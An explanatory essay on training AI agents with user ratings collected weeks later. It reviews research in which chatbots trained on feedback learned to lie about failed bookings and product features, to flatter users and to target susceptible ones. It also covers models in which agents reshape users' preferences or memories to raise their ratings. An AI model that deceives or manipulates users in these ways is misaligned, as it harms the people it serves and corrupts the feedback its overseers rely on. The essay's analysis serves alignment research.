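# How AI agents scored on later user ratings could shape what users remember and report

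## What a delayed user rating measures

AI agents are programs, built on large language models, that carry out tasks for people, such as looking things up, operating software, making bookings and purchases, and giving advice. Developers train them partly on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the highly scored ones. People usually give the score at the end of the interaction, before anyone knows how things turned out. They give a delayed rating days or weeks later, when the results are known.

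Delayed ratings are appealing because users can't judge advice about a course, a diet or a used car five minutes after hearing it. But a rating collected after 30 days measures the user's memory of the results and beliefs about them, and an agent that has been in touch all month has had some chance to affect both.

### From a score to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training process in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer rates each response using a set of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The signals can cover correctness, safety, or whether users like the answer.

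People cannot score every output during training, so developers often train a second model to predict the scores and use its predictions as the reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's messages. They trained a classifier on a million examples to estimate the chance that a response would get a heart, then rewarded the chatbot for high estimates alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. When optimized too strongly for hearts, the model also began ending conversations with lines that get them, such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

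Immediate user ratings have a poor record on advice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Users in a small trial before launch had liked it, but OpenAI began withdrawing it within days of release. The company thought the click data, combined with other changes, had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

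Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that preferences collected immediately work well when success is immediately visible, as with code that runs or doesn't, but badly for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, and ratings of single answers won't reflect that harm. *Position* proposes opt-in follow-ups with users "days or weeks later", first for evaluation and then, "where validated", as training signals, while conceding that such follow-ups can be biased and sparse. The validation condition is important because validating a delayed rating requires knowing what it measures.

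### A thirty-day language course

Take a case simple enough to do sums on. A user wants to learn some Spanish before a trip. Her AI assistant advises her to buy a particular 30-day course, she buys it, and on day 30 the assistant's developer asks her how much the advice helped. She also happens to sit a language test on the first day and on the last. Suppose she would not have studied at all without the advice. Then the rise in her test score is the actual benefit. (If she would have picked up half of it from a free app anyway, only the other half counts.)

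A rating given on the day she buys the course can only measure how convincing the advice sounded. By day 30, she can base her rating on a month of lessons. But she judges her progress from her impression of how well she speaks now and her memory of how badly she spoke a month ago, rather than from the two test scores. Either the impression or the memory can be wrong. If she remembers her starting level as lower than it was, she will overstate her progress even if no one has flattered her or been dishonest. The gap between the benefit she remembers and the benefit the tests show is her recall distortion.

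Now suppose a hundred users follow the same advice, and not all of them reply when the developer asks. The average of the ratings that come back splits into three parts:

$$\text{average observed rating} = \bar{B} + \bar{D} + S$$

Here $\bar{B}$ is the average actual benefit over all hundred users, and $\bar{D}$ is their average recall distortion. $S$ is the average remembered benefit among the users who reply, minus the average among all hundred. It is included because users who reply may differ from those who don't.

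Suppose the hundred users gain an average of 12 points on the test but remember an average gain of 15. Forty of them reply, and those forty remember an average gain of 18. The other sixty would have reported an average of 13. The developer sees only the 18, which is six points too high. Three of those points come from memory and three from who replied.

This is arithmetic, and it holds for any group of users if people report the gain they remember, on the same scale as the test. But a user who knows the course failed may still give it four stars out of politeness, which would need its own term. The reply term can also be large. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, that the hearts clustered in areas such as emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often gave them to say goodbye. A survey sent a month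 later may do better or worse than these one-tap reactions during a chat, but there is no reason to expect a random sample of users to fill it in.

### Which errors training can exploit

It would be easy to conclude that a rating six points too high is a bad thing to train on. That doesn't follow, because training depends on differences between behaviours and a constant error has no effect on those. Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the agent behaves in way $a$, and $r(a)$ the average rating that follows. Training adjusts the probabilities to raise the expected rating, $\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)$. If every user's memory inflates the benefit by the same amount $c$, the quantity becomes

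$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a)+c\bigr) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) + c,$$

because the probabilities add up to one. The extra $c$ is there whatever the agent does. No change in behaviour makes it bigger, so there is nothing for training to reinforce.

When the distortion depends on the agent's behaviour, training on ratings can favour behaviour that helps the user less. Suppose the agent can recommend a demanding Spanish course and then leave the user alone, which yields a real gain of 12, a distortion of 3 and a reply effect of 3, for a rating of 18. It can instead recommend an easier course and send cheerful weekly notes about the user's progress. The real gain is then only 8, but the notes raise the distortion to 9, and with the same reply effect the rating is 20. Training on the ratings favours the easier course with the notes. If the distortion were 3 in both cases, the ratings would be 18 and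 14, and training would favour the course that taught more Spanish. The reply effect can cause the same problem, since an agent that could arrange for only happy users to receive the survey would raise its rating without improving what anyone learned.

The objection to delayed ratings needs a memory bias that the agent's behaviour can shift, so evidence that human memory is biased is not enough by itself. Even some biases of that kind are harmless. If users remembered every real gain as exactly twice its size, the distortion would be larger for some courses of action than for others, but the better course would still get the higher rating. But a constant bias can do damage when the rating scale has a maximum. If rosy memories lead everyone to give five stars, good and bad advice score the same, and the developer learns nothing from the ratings.

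This can happen whenever an agent's behaviour varies and training favours whatever scored well, even if the agent has no wish to deceive anybody. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small safety-trained chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users, played by another language model. In one task the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see, and users tended to respond badly when told about it. The training method repeatedly sampled replies at random from the current model and shifted the model towards the well-rated ones and away from the badly rated ones, with no special means of searching for clever strategies. Within a few rounds, harmful behaviour had appeared across the test settings. In the booking task, the chatbot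 learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, or to nudge them out of making the trip.

In a therapy-style setting from the same work, the model learned to single out susceptible users even when they made up only 2% of users. This affects the decomposition because an average over all users can look normal while the distortion is concentrated in a few people.

The ratings in the booking experiment were immediate, though. A user who gave a rating after the flight date would presumably have noticed the missing ticket.

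### Three views, and the missing experiment

On the hindsight view, later ratings are safer because a user who has seen the results is harder to mislead than one who is still guessing at them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to get this advantage without the wait by using hindsight simulation, which shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate. On the influence view, delay gives the agent more time to influence the user, and more of the user's beliefs and standards to influence. This matters most under a final-reward objective, which scores the whole course of events by the standards and beliefs the user holds at the end. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical assistant, trained to maximise a user's future satisfaction, that soothes her worries about her health instead of helping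 her eat better, and leaves her truly satisfied. On the third view, what users noted or measured at the time, such as how each week's lessons went, should count instead of their later verdict.

The evidence on this dispute is mostly indirect. Psychologists have studied for decades how people misremember events, mostly without AI. A newer and much smaller set of experiments tests whether chatbots can mislead people's memories. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a video of a robbery and had some of them answer a chatbot's questions about it, five of which contained false details. The chatbot praised and elaborated on wrong answers. People who had talked to it later reported false memories on 36.4% of the misleading items, compared with 10.8% for people who had gone straight to the memory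 test. After a week the figures were 36.8% and 20.4%, so the effect lasted, but the gap narrowed as the comparison group's memories got worse. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment with 180 people, found that discussing an article with a misleading chatbot produced more false recollections than reading a misleading summary of it. In both studies the researchers set the chatbot up to mislead, rather than training it on ratings and observing whether it became misleading.

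Two studies, one by Williams and colleagues and one by Liang and colleagues, trained models on feedback and saw their behaviour change, but the raters were language models simulating people, so there was no human memory to distort. Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people to judge the trained models, but showed them the outcome right after the advice rather than weeks later.

A single experiment would settle most of these questions and directly test both the main hope and the main worry about delayed ratings. It would train an agent on ratings that real people give weeks after it helps them, measure independently how much they gained, and check whether their memory of the gain becomes less accurate as training continues. As of December 2026, searches of AI preprints and news coverage have found no such experiment, though one could exist in the medical or psychological literature.

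In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), about 320 people set goals with a chatbot, with a questionnaire or in a control condition. They rated how likely they were to recommend the experience, once at the end and again two weeks later. People rated the chatbot 0.86 standard deviations higher than the control condition the first time and 0.32 higher the second. Both comparisons include the same number of people, so the drop probably isn't due to a change in who answered. The first rating may have overstated the chatbot's advantage, or people may have partly forgotten a real difference by the second. No one trained a model on these ratings, and the ratings alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

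Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) did train on real people's later behaviour in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. They rewarded a mental-health chatbot run by their company, Slingshot AI, according to predictions of what users would do later, including whether they would return within days. In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, the share returning after a week rose by 2.6 percentage points. Returning is not a rating, however, and the team did not measure memory. They decided against using a standard questionnaire on depressive symptoms partly because people tire of surveys and drop out, which is another example of the reply term.

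Simulations by Zhu and colleagues also show how a delayed target can fail. Rewarding predicted returns alone achieved only about half as much as rewarding a blend of 26 signals, most of them available much sooner, because a distant and infrequent outcome provides little information about which of two replies was better. Rewarding user agreement alone did nearly as well as the blend on predicted returns. It also made simulated users write shorter messages with fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues attributed to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. A developer with one rating per user per month would face the same shortage of signal. The natural fix, one of the options Anderson and colleagues list, is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from the conversation so far and to reward the prediction. For the language course, that would mean rewarding the agent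 on day 1 for conversations that the model predicts will lead to a satisfied customer on day 30.

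## The case that hindsight makes ratings safer

A rating of the Spanish course on day 1 is a forecast, and people seem to judge most unfinished things this way. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that raters who see only part of a sequence of events imagine its likely outcome and judge that. The agent has much more control over how fast the user expects to learn Spanish than over how fast she learns it, because most of what she knows about the course came from the agent.

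If an agent promises a user that she will become fluent, and this raises her rating on day 1, the same promise will probably lower her rating on day 30. Liang and colleagues expressed this intuition behind the hindsight view mathematically and tested part of it.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

In their model, the user first talks to the AI and then acts on what she heard. Her utility is the total of how well things go for her in the acting phase, with later moments counting somewhat less:

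$$U=\sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

The conversation ends at time $k$, and the results take $N$ steps to arrive. At each step, $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is what the user does, $r$ is how good that is by her own preferences, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below one. $EU(s,z)$ is the utility she would get on average if the world is in state $s$ and she leaves the conversation in state of mind $z$. Her state of mind matters because it guides what she does next.

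The foresight value is the utility she expects, given her beliefs $b$ about the world after the conversation:

$$\overrightarrow{V}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The hindsight value takes the state of the world from somewhere else, namely a world model $P^{W}$, which is an AI model that generates outcomes:

$$\overleftarrow{V}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^{W}}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

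The formulas differ only in whose beliefs about the state of the world they use. The AI can change the user's beliefs by talking to her, so it can raise the foresight value without helping her.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and the cheapest set's listing doesn't give its resolution. Suppose also that 30% of such sets have 8K, and that she scores a suitable purchase as 1, an unsuitable one as −1 and no purchase as 0. If the chatbot admits it doesn't know the resolution, she leaves without buying and the score is 0. If it assures her that the set has 8K and she becomes 95% certain, she buys it and expects a score of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If she rates the chatbot on that expectation, training favours the lie. If she rates it after seeing the outcome, the lie still gets her to buy, but its average score is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. Honesty still scores 0, so training favours honesty.

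In the second case, the chatbot's words still affect her score through what she decides to buy, which is fine because good advice works by changing what people do. But once she has bought the set, nothing the chatbot said can change its resolution.

With a simulated outcome, hindsight only helps if the simulator doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims. A simulator that had read the conversation might generate a future in which the television has 8K because the chatbot said so, and the lie would again raise the chatbot's rating. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. They add that the simulator can even be inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them.

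That last point is right, but it's easy to read too much into it. Suppose the simulator wrongly thinks that 60% of such sets have 8K. Then a purchase scores 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 on average, more than the 0 for honesty, so training favours the lie. The chatbot can't make the simulator's error bigger, but it can talk customers into buying whatever the simulator overrates. Real outcomes don't have this problem, which is one reason to wait for them rather than simulate them.

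How long to wait depends on the advice. Liang and colleagues prove that if the hindsight covers $N$ steps, the measured difference between two ways of advising is off from the true difference by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the best and worst possible rewards per step. As a share of the largest difference there could be, this is just $\gamma^{N+1}$. If each day counts 10% less than the day before, a week of hindsight leaves a possible error of 43%, and 30 days leave 4%. If each day counts only 1% less, 30 days still leave 73%. These are worst cases, but a month is plenty for a television and not much for a change of career.

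### Training on forecasts and on outcomes

The experiments cover shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each scenario, the chatbot has a table of three options with a price and eight features for each, some marked as unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask about them. Each customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and some also want the lowest price.

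Llama-3.1-70B, a language model made by Meta, served as both the simulator and the customers. As a customer, it consulted the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy, if anything, and said which store's service it preferred. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of these preferences for each kind of advice to train smaller models as the chatbots. Under immediate feedback, the customer gave its preference without seeing any outcome. Under partial hindsight, it first saw some information about how the purchase turned out, and under full hindsight it saw all of it.

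True utility was computed from the table of features and did not depend on anyone's opinion. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one scenario, two televisions met the requirement of 8K resolution, at $1,438 and $1,860, so the first would score 1 and the second 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a third television at $1,010, whose resolution the table left unspecified. It said the television had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight recommended the one at $1,438.

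The table gives the shopping results for the smaller of the two chatbot models, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. Liang and colleagues used two training methods, PPO and DPO. In PPO, the chatbot keeps producing new answers, which are scored by a learned predictor of the preferences. DPO trains the chatbot directly on a fixed set of preferences.

| Method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
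|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Full hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Full hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction was almost at its maximum, but the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. Satisfaction rose and utility fell as training went on. PPO did more harm than DPO, as expected if the problem comes from searching for answers that score well. Satisfaction and utility also diverged for restaurants and courses.

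The results also bear on the worry about bad simulators. When the team replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own much smaller model, true utility under PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71. So the smaller model's errors did not bring the lying back, at least in a world this simple.

In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined more closely what immediate feedback had taught the models. The researchers had the chatbot describe the feature that the customer wanted in the cheapest item. When the table didn't show whether the item had the feature, the share of answers claiming that it did rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% after. When the table showed that the item lacked it, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Probes of the model's probability estimates suggested that it had become less likely to report the facts, but not much more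 confused about them. The loss of utility associated with true but misleading statements also grew, from 0.49 to 0.89.

A chatbot trained on partial hindsight still misled a customer. She wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the table listed two, at $950 and $770. The chatbot told her that only the $950 one qualified, and she bought it. The machine did what she needed, so the outcome gave her no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues say the chatbot made this error because partial hindsight doesn't cover the items the customer didn't buy.

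I think of this as the most important result for delayed ratings, because real hindsight is nearly always partial.

Without relying on the agent's account, users can usually observe how their choice turned out, but not how the options they passed up would have. Our Spanish learner knows how her month went, but not how it would have gone with a better course. *A Regret Minimization Framework* argues that people weigh such alternatives when they judge a decision, and may prefer a choice that actually brought less reward if it would have turned out well in more of the plausible cases. If so, the agent's account of the alternatives can affect a rating even when the user knows everything that happened.

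### The study with 200 people

All of this training used simulated customers. To check that the simulation resembled people, Liang and colleagues had 30 participants judge each of ten scenarios. The model's preferred store matched the majority's choice every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and majority votes don't show how much individuals disagreed.

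The main human study tested the chatbots on 200 people recruited online. The researchers picked ten shopping scenarios at random from the test set and assigned 20 people to each. For each scenario, ten people used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other ten used one trained on partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked about the feature or the price, and got answers the chatbot had generated in advance. They then bought something or left, and rated the service from 1 to 5.

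Next, buyers learned whether their item met the requirement, while people who hadn't bought anything learned nothing new. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
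| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings differed by only 0.05. With about 100 people per chatbot and ratings this spread out, chance alone would usually produce a bigger difference. Yet one chatbot left people worse off than if they had bought nothing, and the other left them clearly better off. Participants could not tell the two apart until they learned the outcome, and then their ratings differed by more than a full point. This is the best evidence for the hindsight view because real people gave the ratings.

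The individual ratings support the same conclusion. Immediate ratings of the chatbot trained on hindsight correlated with true utility, so satisfied customers had usually been well served. The other chatbot's ratings had no significant correlation with true utility.

The study's 200 participants reacted to answers that were prepared in advance and covered only ten scenarios for each chatbot. Liang and colleagues found false information in 80% of the scenarios for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and in none for the other. The result is therefore strong evidence that people rate a chatbot lower when they discover it misinformed them, but weaker evidence about how the two kinds of training compare across other products or subtler faults.

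### Follow-ups in ordinary use

Anderson and colleagues want to extend the same idea from easily checked facts, such as whether a television has 8K, to relationships, habits and hard decisions, where the outcome takes longer to appear and is harder to measure. They propose that AI companies offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Ordinary preference training would remain the default for work such as coding and summarising. In the new mode, users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks with them, or a coach who challenges them.

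The delayed follow-ups would measure things like regret, clarity and progress towards goals, and developers would train on them only after validating them. For studies, Anderson and colleagues also suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

They describe three kinds of training signal, at rising cost. The cheapest scores single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty instead of settling it too early. The most expensive compares whole courses of conversation and prefers those that end in less regret. In between is the predictor of eventual outcomes, which Anderson and colleagues would use through a technique called potential-based shaping. In its simplest form, the agent receives a bonus at each turn equal to the change in the predicted outcome $\Phi$. Over a conversation of $T$ turns the bonuses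 add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t\bigr)=\Phi_T-\Phi_0.$$

If the developer fixes $\Phi_T$ at zero, the bonuses add up to a total that depends only on where the conversation started, which the agent can't change. They help training work out which turns mattered without changing which behaviour the delayed measure rewards most. Anderson and colleagues state that this doesn't help anyone choose the right measure. If the follow-up rewards rosy memories, shaping will just help the agent learn to produce them faster.

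One objection they consider is that long-term measurement is too noisy and too invasive of privacy to train on. They reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives in the long run and which nobody audits. That is a fair criticism of current practice, but it doesn't show that a follow-up survey would be accurate. Regret is also a doubtful measure by itself, because a user who never notices what she missed won't regret it.

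### Hindsight without a wait

The experiments by Liang and colleagues differ from the proposal by Anderson and colleagues in several important ways. In the human study, the median participant finished the whole session in 4 minutes and 54 seconds, which left little time to forget what the chatbot had said. The researchers stated the outcome plainly, so participants didn't have to work it out from weeks of mixed experience, and the chatbot couldn't talk to them between the purchase and the second rating. The researchers also assigned the requirement, and nobody would take the product home.

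The human study supports showing users the outcome and then asking for a rating, because it varied what people knew and kept the delay close to zero. In an early workshop version of the work, Liang and colleagues described the hindsight "gained by simply delaying human feedback", but waiting a month before asking is a different procedure because the user has to recall the outcome. For the Spanish course, the closer equivalent of the study would be to show the learner her two test scores on day 30 before she rates the advice.

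The theory has the same gap. In the first full version of the paper, Liang and colleagues assume that the person "can accurately estimate all rewards received so far". In the terms used for the Spanish course, this sets recall distortion to zero. The proof about longer horizons also depends on this assumption, because more hindsight brings the rating closer to the truth only if the rater adds up the results correctly, however long ago they happened. An agent that alters what people remember, as the chatbot in the robbery-video experiment did, violates the assumption.

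The group's later work doesn't close this gap. *Machine Bullshit* examines models trained on immediate feedback and doesn't test delayed ratings. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) say in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* that the hindsight idea directly motivated their design, an agent that keeps notes on each user's preferences and accepts corrections after it acts. They tested it on simulated household tasks and online shopping, and changed the users' preferences partway through. After the change, an agent that could only ask questions before acting chose correctly in 35.7% of the household tasks, because it relied on its old notes and stopped asking. An agent that could only take corrections after acting chose correctly in 68.3%.

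Feedback after the fact has the advantage of catching mistakes the agent doesn't know it is making. However, the corrections came from simulated users immediately after each action. In the shopping tasks, a fixed rule checked each purchase against a list of acceptable features and identified the wrong feature, so the result could not depend on anyone's memory.

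## The case that delay gives the agent more to influence

After a customer buys a television, a chatbot can still change how much she cares about its resolution. Suppose the set doesn't have 8K, and over the next month the chatbot persuades her that nobody can see the difference from a sofa. She will rate the chatbot's buying advice higher on day 30 than she would have on the day the set arrived, even though she remembers the purchase correctly and knows the set lacks 8K.

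In ordinary use, the person who gives a delayed rating has spent weeks with the agent, and it may have changed what she counts as a good result. The formulas for foresight and hindsight value leave this possibility out because they use one set of preferences that the conversation can't change. The human study by Liang and colleagues was too short to show such a change.

### A model in which the user can change

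The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is a Markov decision process. An agent's actions move the world from one state to the next, and a fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function vary with a person's cognitive state, written $\theta$, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. In their model, each action $a_t$ can change both the state of the world $s_t$ and the person's state $\theta_t$.

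$R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ is the score that a person in state $\theta$ would give to a step, including a step that happened while she was in some other state. A month of events therefore has no single score until someone decides which version of the person does the scoring. Under the real-time objective, she scores each step by the standards she has at that step:

$$U_{\text{real-time}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

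Under the initial-reward objective, the person she was at the start scores everything:

$$U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Under the final-reward objective, the person she has become after $H$ steps scores everything:

$$U_{\text{final}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

For the Spanish learner, the real-time objective adds up how good she thought each lesson was on the day she took it. The initial-reward objective scores the whole month by what she wanted when she signed up. The final-reward objective scores it by her standards on day 30, roughly as a delayed rating does. A decent reason to use her later standards is that people's judgement tends to improve with experience, but the objective doesn't account for why her judgement changed.

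An agent can exploit the delay without distorting what the user remembers. If a learner wanted to pass a test, but the agent's weekly notes convince her that feeling relaxed in conversation is what counts, she can remember her test scores exactly and still give five stars to a course that taught her little.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example from Carroll and colleagues has a man called Bob and an AI with two possible actions. It can leave him alone, or it can show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If it later leaves him alone, he goes back to normal. The two versions of Bob score the actions very differently:

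| | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Under the final-reward objective, influencing Bob is optimal even over a single step. If the AI shows him the material, he ends the step as a conspiracy theorist and scores the action at 100. If it leaves him alone, he ends the step unchanged and scores that at 10. Showing him the material would still be optimal if the original Bob scored it at minus a million, because the objective counts only the score he gives at the end of the step.

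Under the real-time objective, the original Bob gets to score the first step, before the material has changed him, so influence starts with a loss of 100. Every later step earns 100. After $n$ steps the total is $100(n-1)-100$, compared with $10n$ for leaving him alone:

| Steps | Real-time: leave alone | Real-time: influence | Final: leave alone | Final: influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
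| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |

The real-time objective, which adds up feedback as it comes in, favours influencing Bob once the horizon reaches three steps. It delays the problem without removing it, because Bob's feedback after he has changed can outweigh the feedback he gave before.

The initial-reward objective leaves Bob as he originally was, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one, even if he came to his senses along the way. It can also push people away from their starting point. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI serving his initial wishes would steer him into poetry and keep him at it even after he came to hate it.

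The numbers are invented, and the story attached to them matters a great deal. The same numbers describe an AI personal trainer that gets a tired woman off her couch. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but she is glad of it once she has some energy. Most people would object to the AI in Bob's story and forgive the trainer, yet the final-reward objective favours both because it rewards any influence that the user ends up approving of. Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, which permits influence only if every version of the person prefers it to having no AI at all.

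They also liken ordinary RLHF to the final-reward objective, since raters judge a response after reading it, when any flattery or false confidence has already affected them. If that is right, even an immediate rating gives the agent a reason to influence the rater. Delaying the rating then gives the agent a month instead of five minutes to act on an incentive it already has.

### What a longer horizon changes

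How much the extra time matters depends on the optimisation horizon, the number of steps over which training counts reward. Carroll and colleagues reviewed earlier arguments for the safety of shorter horizons and of longer ones. They found that both could be right, because lengthening the horizon changes the incentive in three separate ways.

Delaying the rating makes more kinds of influence possible. If lowering a user's expectations takes twenty steps, an agent whose training episodes end after five can never carry out the plan, so training can't reinforce it.

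Influence also has more time to make up for the reward lost in bringing it about, as it did with Bob on the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for the real-time objective. They assume a finite world with no randomness, in which the person has two possible sets of standards and can't go back after switching. If the long-run average reward per step is higher after the switch than the best average available without it, the objective always favours causing the switch when the horizon is long enough. The agent gives up reward to cause the switch only once, so the loss per step approaches zero as the horizon grows.

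The remaining effect favours delay. Clickbait gets more engagement today, but it leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, so they engage less afterwards. A recommender trained only on the next click will serve clickbait. Training over a longer horizon discourages this, because clickbait lowers total engagement over that period. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

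The final-reward objective does better than the other two in the clickbait example. A disillusioned user looks back and scores the clickbait badly, so the best policy under final reward never serves it. The real-time objective still allows clickbait on the last step, when there is no later engagement to lose, and the best policy under initial reward serves it throughout.

The difference between Bob and the clickbait reader is central to the disagreement between the hindsight and influence views. The AI changes both of them, but Bob comes to approve of what it did, while the reader comes to resent it. Delayed ratings penalize influence that people later resent but reward influence that they later endorse. A customer who finds out that her television lacks 8K is like the clickbait reader, so the experiments by Liang and colleagues could show the benefit of hindsight, but they included no one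 who, like Bob, came to approve of the AI's influence.

A developer also can't simply look for a delay that is long enough to be safe. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, leaving the user alone gives a reward of 1 per step, while influencing the user gives −10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on as the influence wears off. The total of these real-time rewards is higher with influence if the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps, and lower otherwise. If a step is a day, training on one or two weeks of feedback would favour influence, and training on three days or a month of it would not. To choose the right delay, the developer would have to know in advance how the influence builds up and how quickly it fades, and a real agent has many kinds of influence available. Carroll and colleagues point out that a horizon long enough to remove the incentive for clickbait might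 create an incentive to get users addicted.

Training the agent one reply at a time doesn't shorten the horizon if each reply is rewarded according to a prediction of the day-30 rating, which is close to the outcome predictor that Anderson and colleagues suggest. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that always picks the item with the best predicted long-term result, and whose developer keeps retraining it on what happens next. If the predictions are accurate enough, it ends up behaving like an agent trained on the whole period. The horizon that matters is the one in the measure, so rewarding predicted satisfaction on day 30 gives the agent a 30-day horizon.

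### Training on simulated users

The points above concern which behaviour would score best. Williams and colleagues, a team that included Carroll, provided an early demonstration that training can find that behaviour. Besides the failed bookings, they built three other settings. In one, users talked to a therapy-style chatbot about problems such as gambling or drinking, and often wanted permission to carry on. In another, users asked slanted political questions. In the last, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time.

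The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the language model playing the user scored its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the top sixteenth of conversations became thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth became thumbs-down ones. The researchers trained the chatbot on these with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of side-by-side comparisons.

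When a simulated pharmacist with a scratch-card habit talked about taking medication from work to sell, the trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her on how to avoid getting caught. In the political setting, it learned to agree strongly with users no matter how extreme their views were. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful under the same training.

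The setting in which users consider doing something harmful comes closest to a delayed rating, because the user acts before giving some of the feedback. One simulated user asks whether online bingo is a safe way to unwind, and worries that it could lead to worse gambling. After the chatbot answers, a second model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. The user then continues the conversation and rates what follows. Users who did the harmful thing had a good time and tended to rate the chatbot higher. Over training, the chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead.

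Here, feedback given after the action made the chatbot worse, which counts against the idea that any rating given after the event is safer than one given before it. But the researchers had scripted the simulated user to have a good time, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. The conversation also ended before any gambling debts could arrive, so a defender of hindsight would reply that the rating came too soon.

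Long contact could also help an agent work out which users are susceptible. In the main version of the experiments with a small susceptible minority, the chatbot could read in its notes that certain users were gullible. Williams and colleagues then removed that clue, in populations where half the users were susceptible. When the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target the ones who liked red, and did so faster than before. When the opening messages were identical, it had to find out who was susceptible by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the rest. It had only a few messages to go on, and an agent that had spent a month with someone would have far more.

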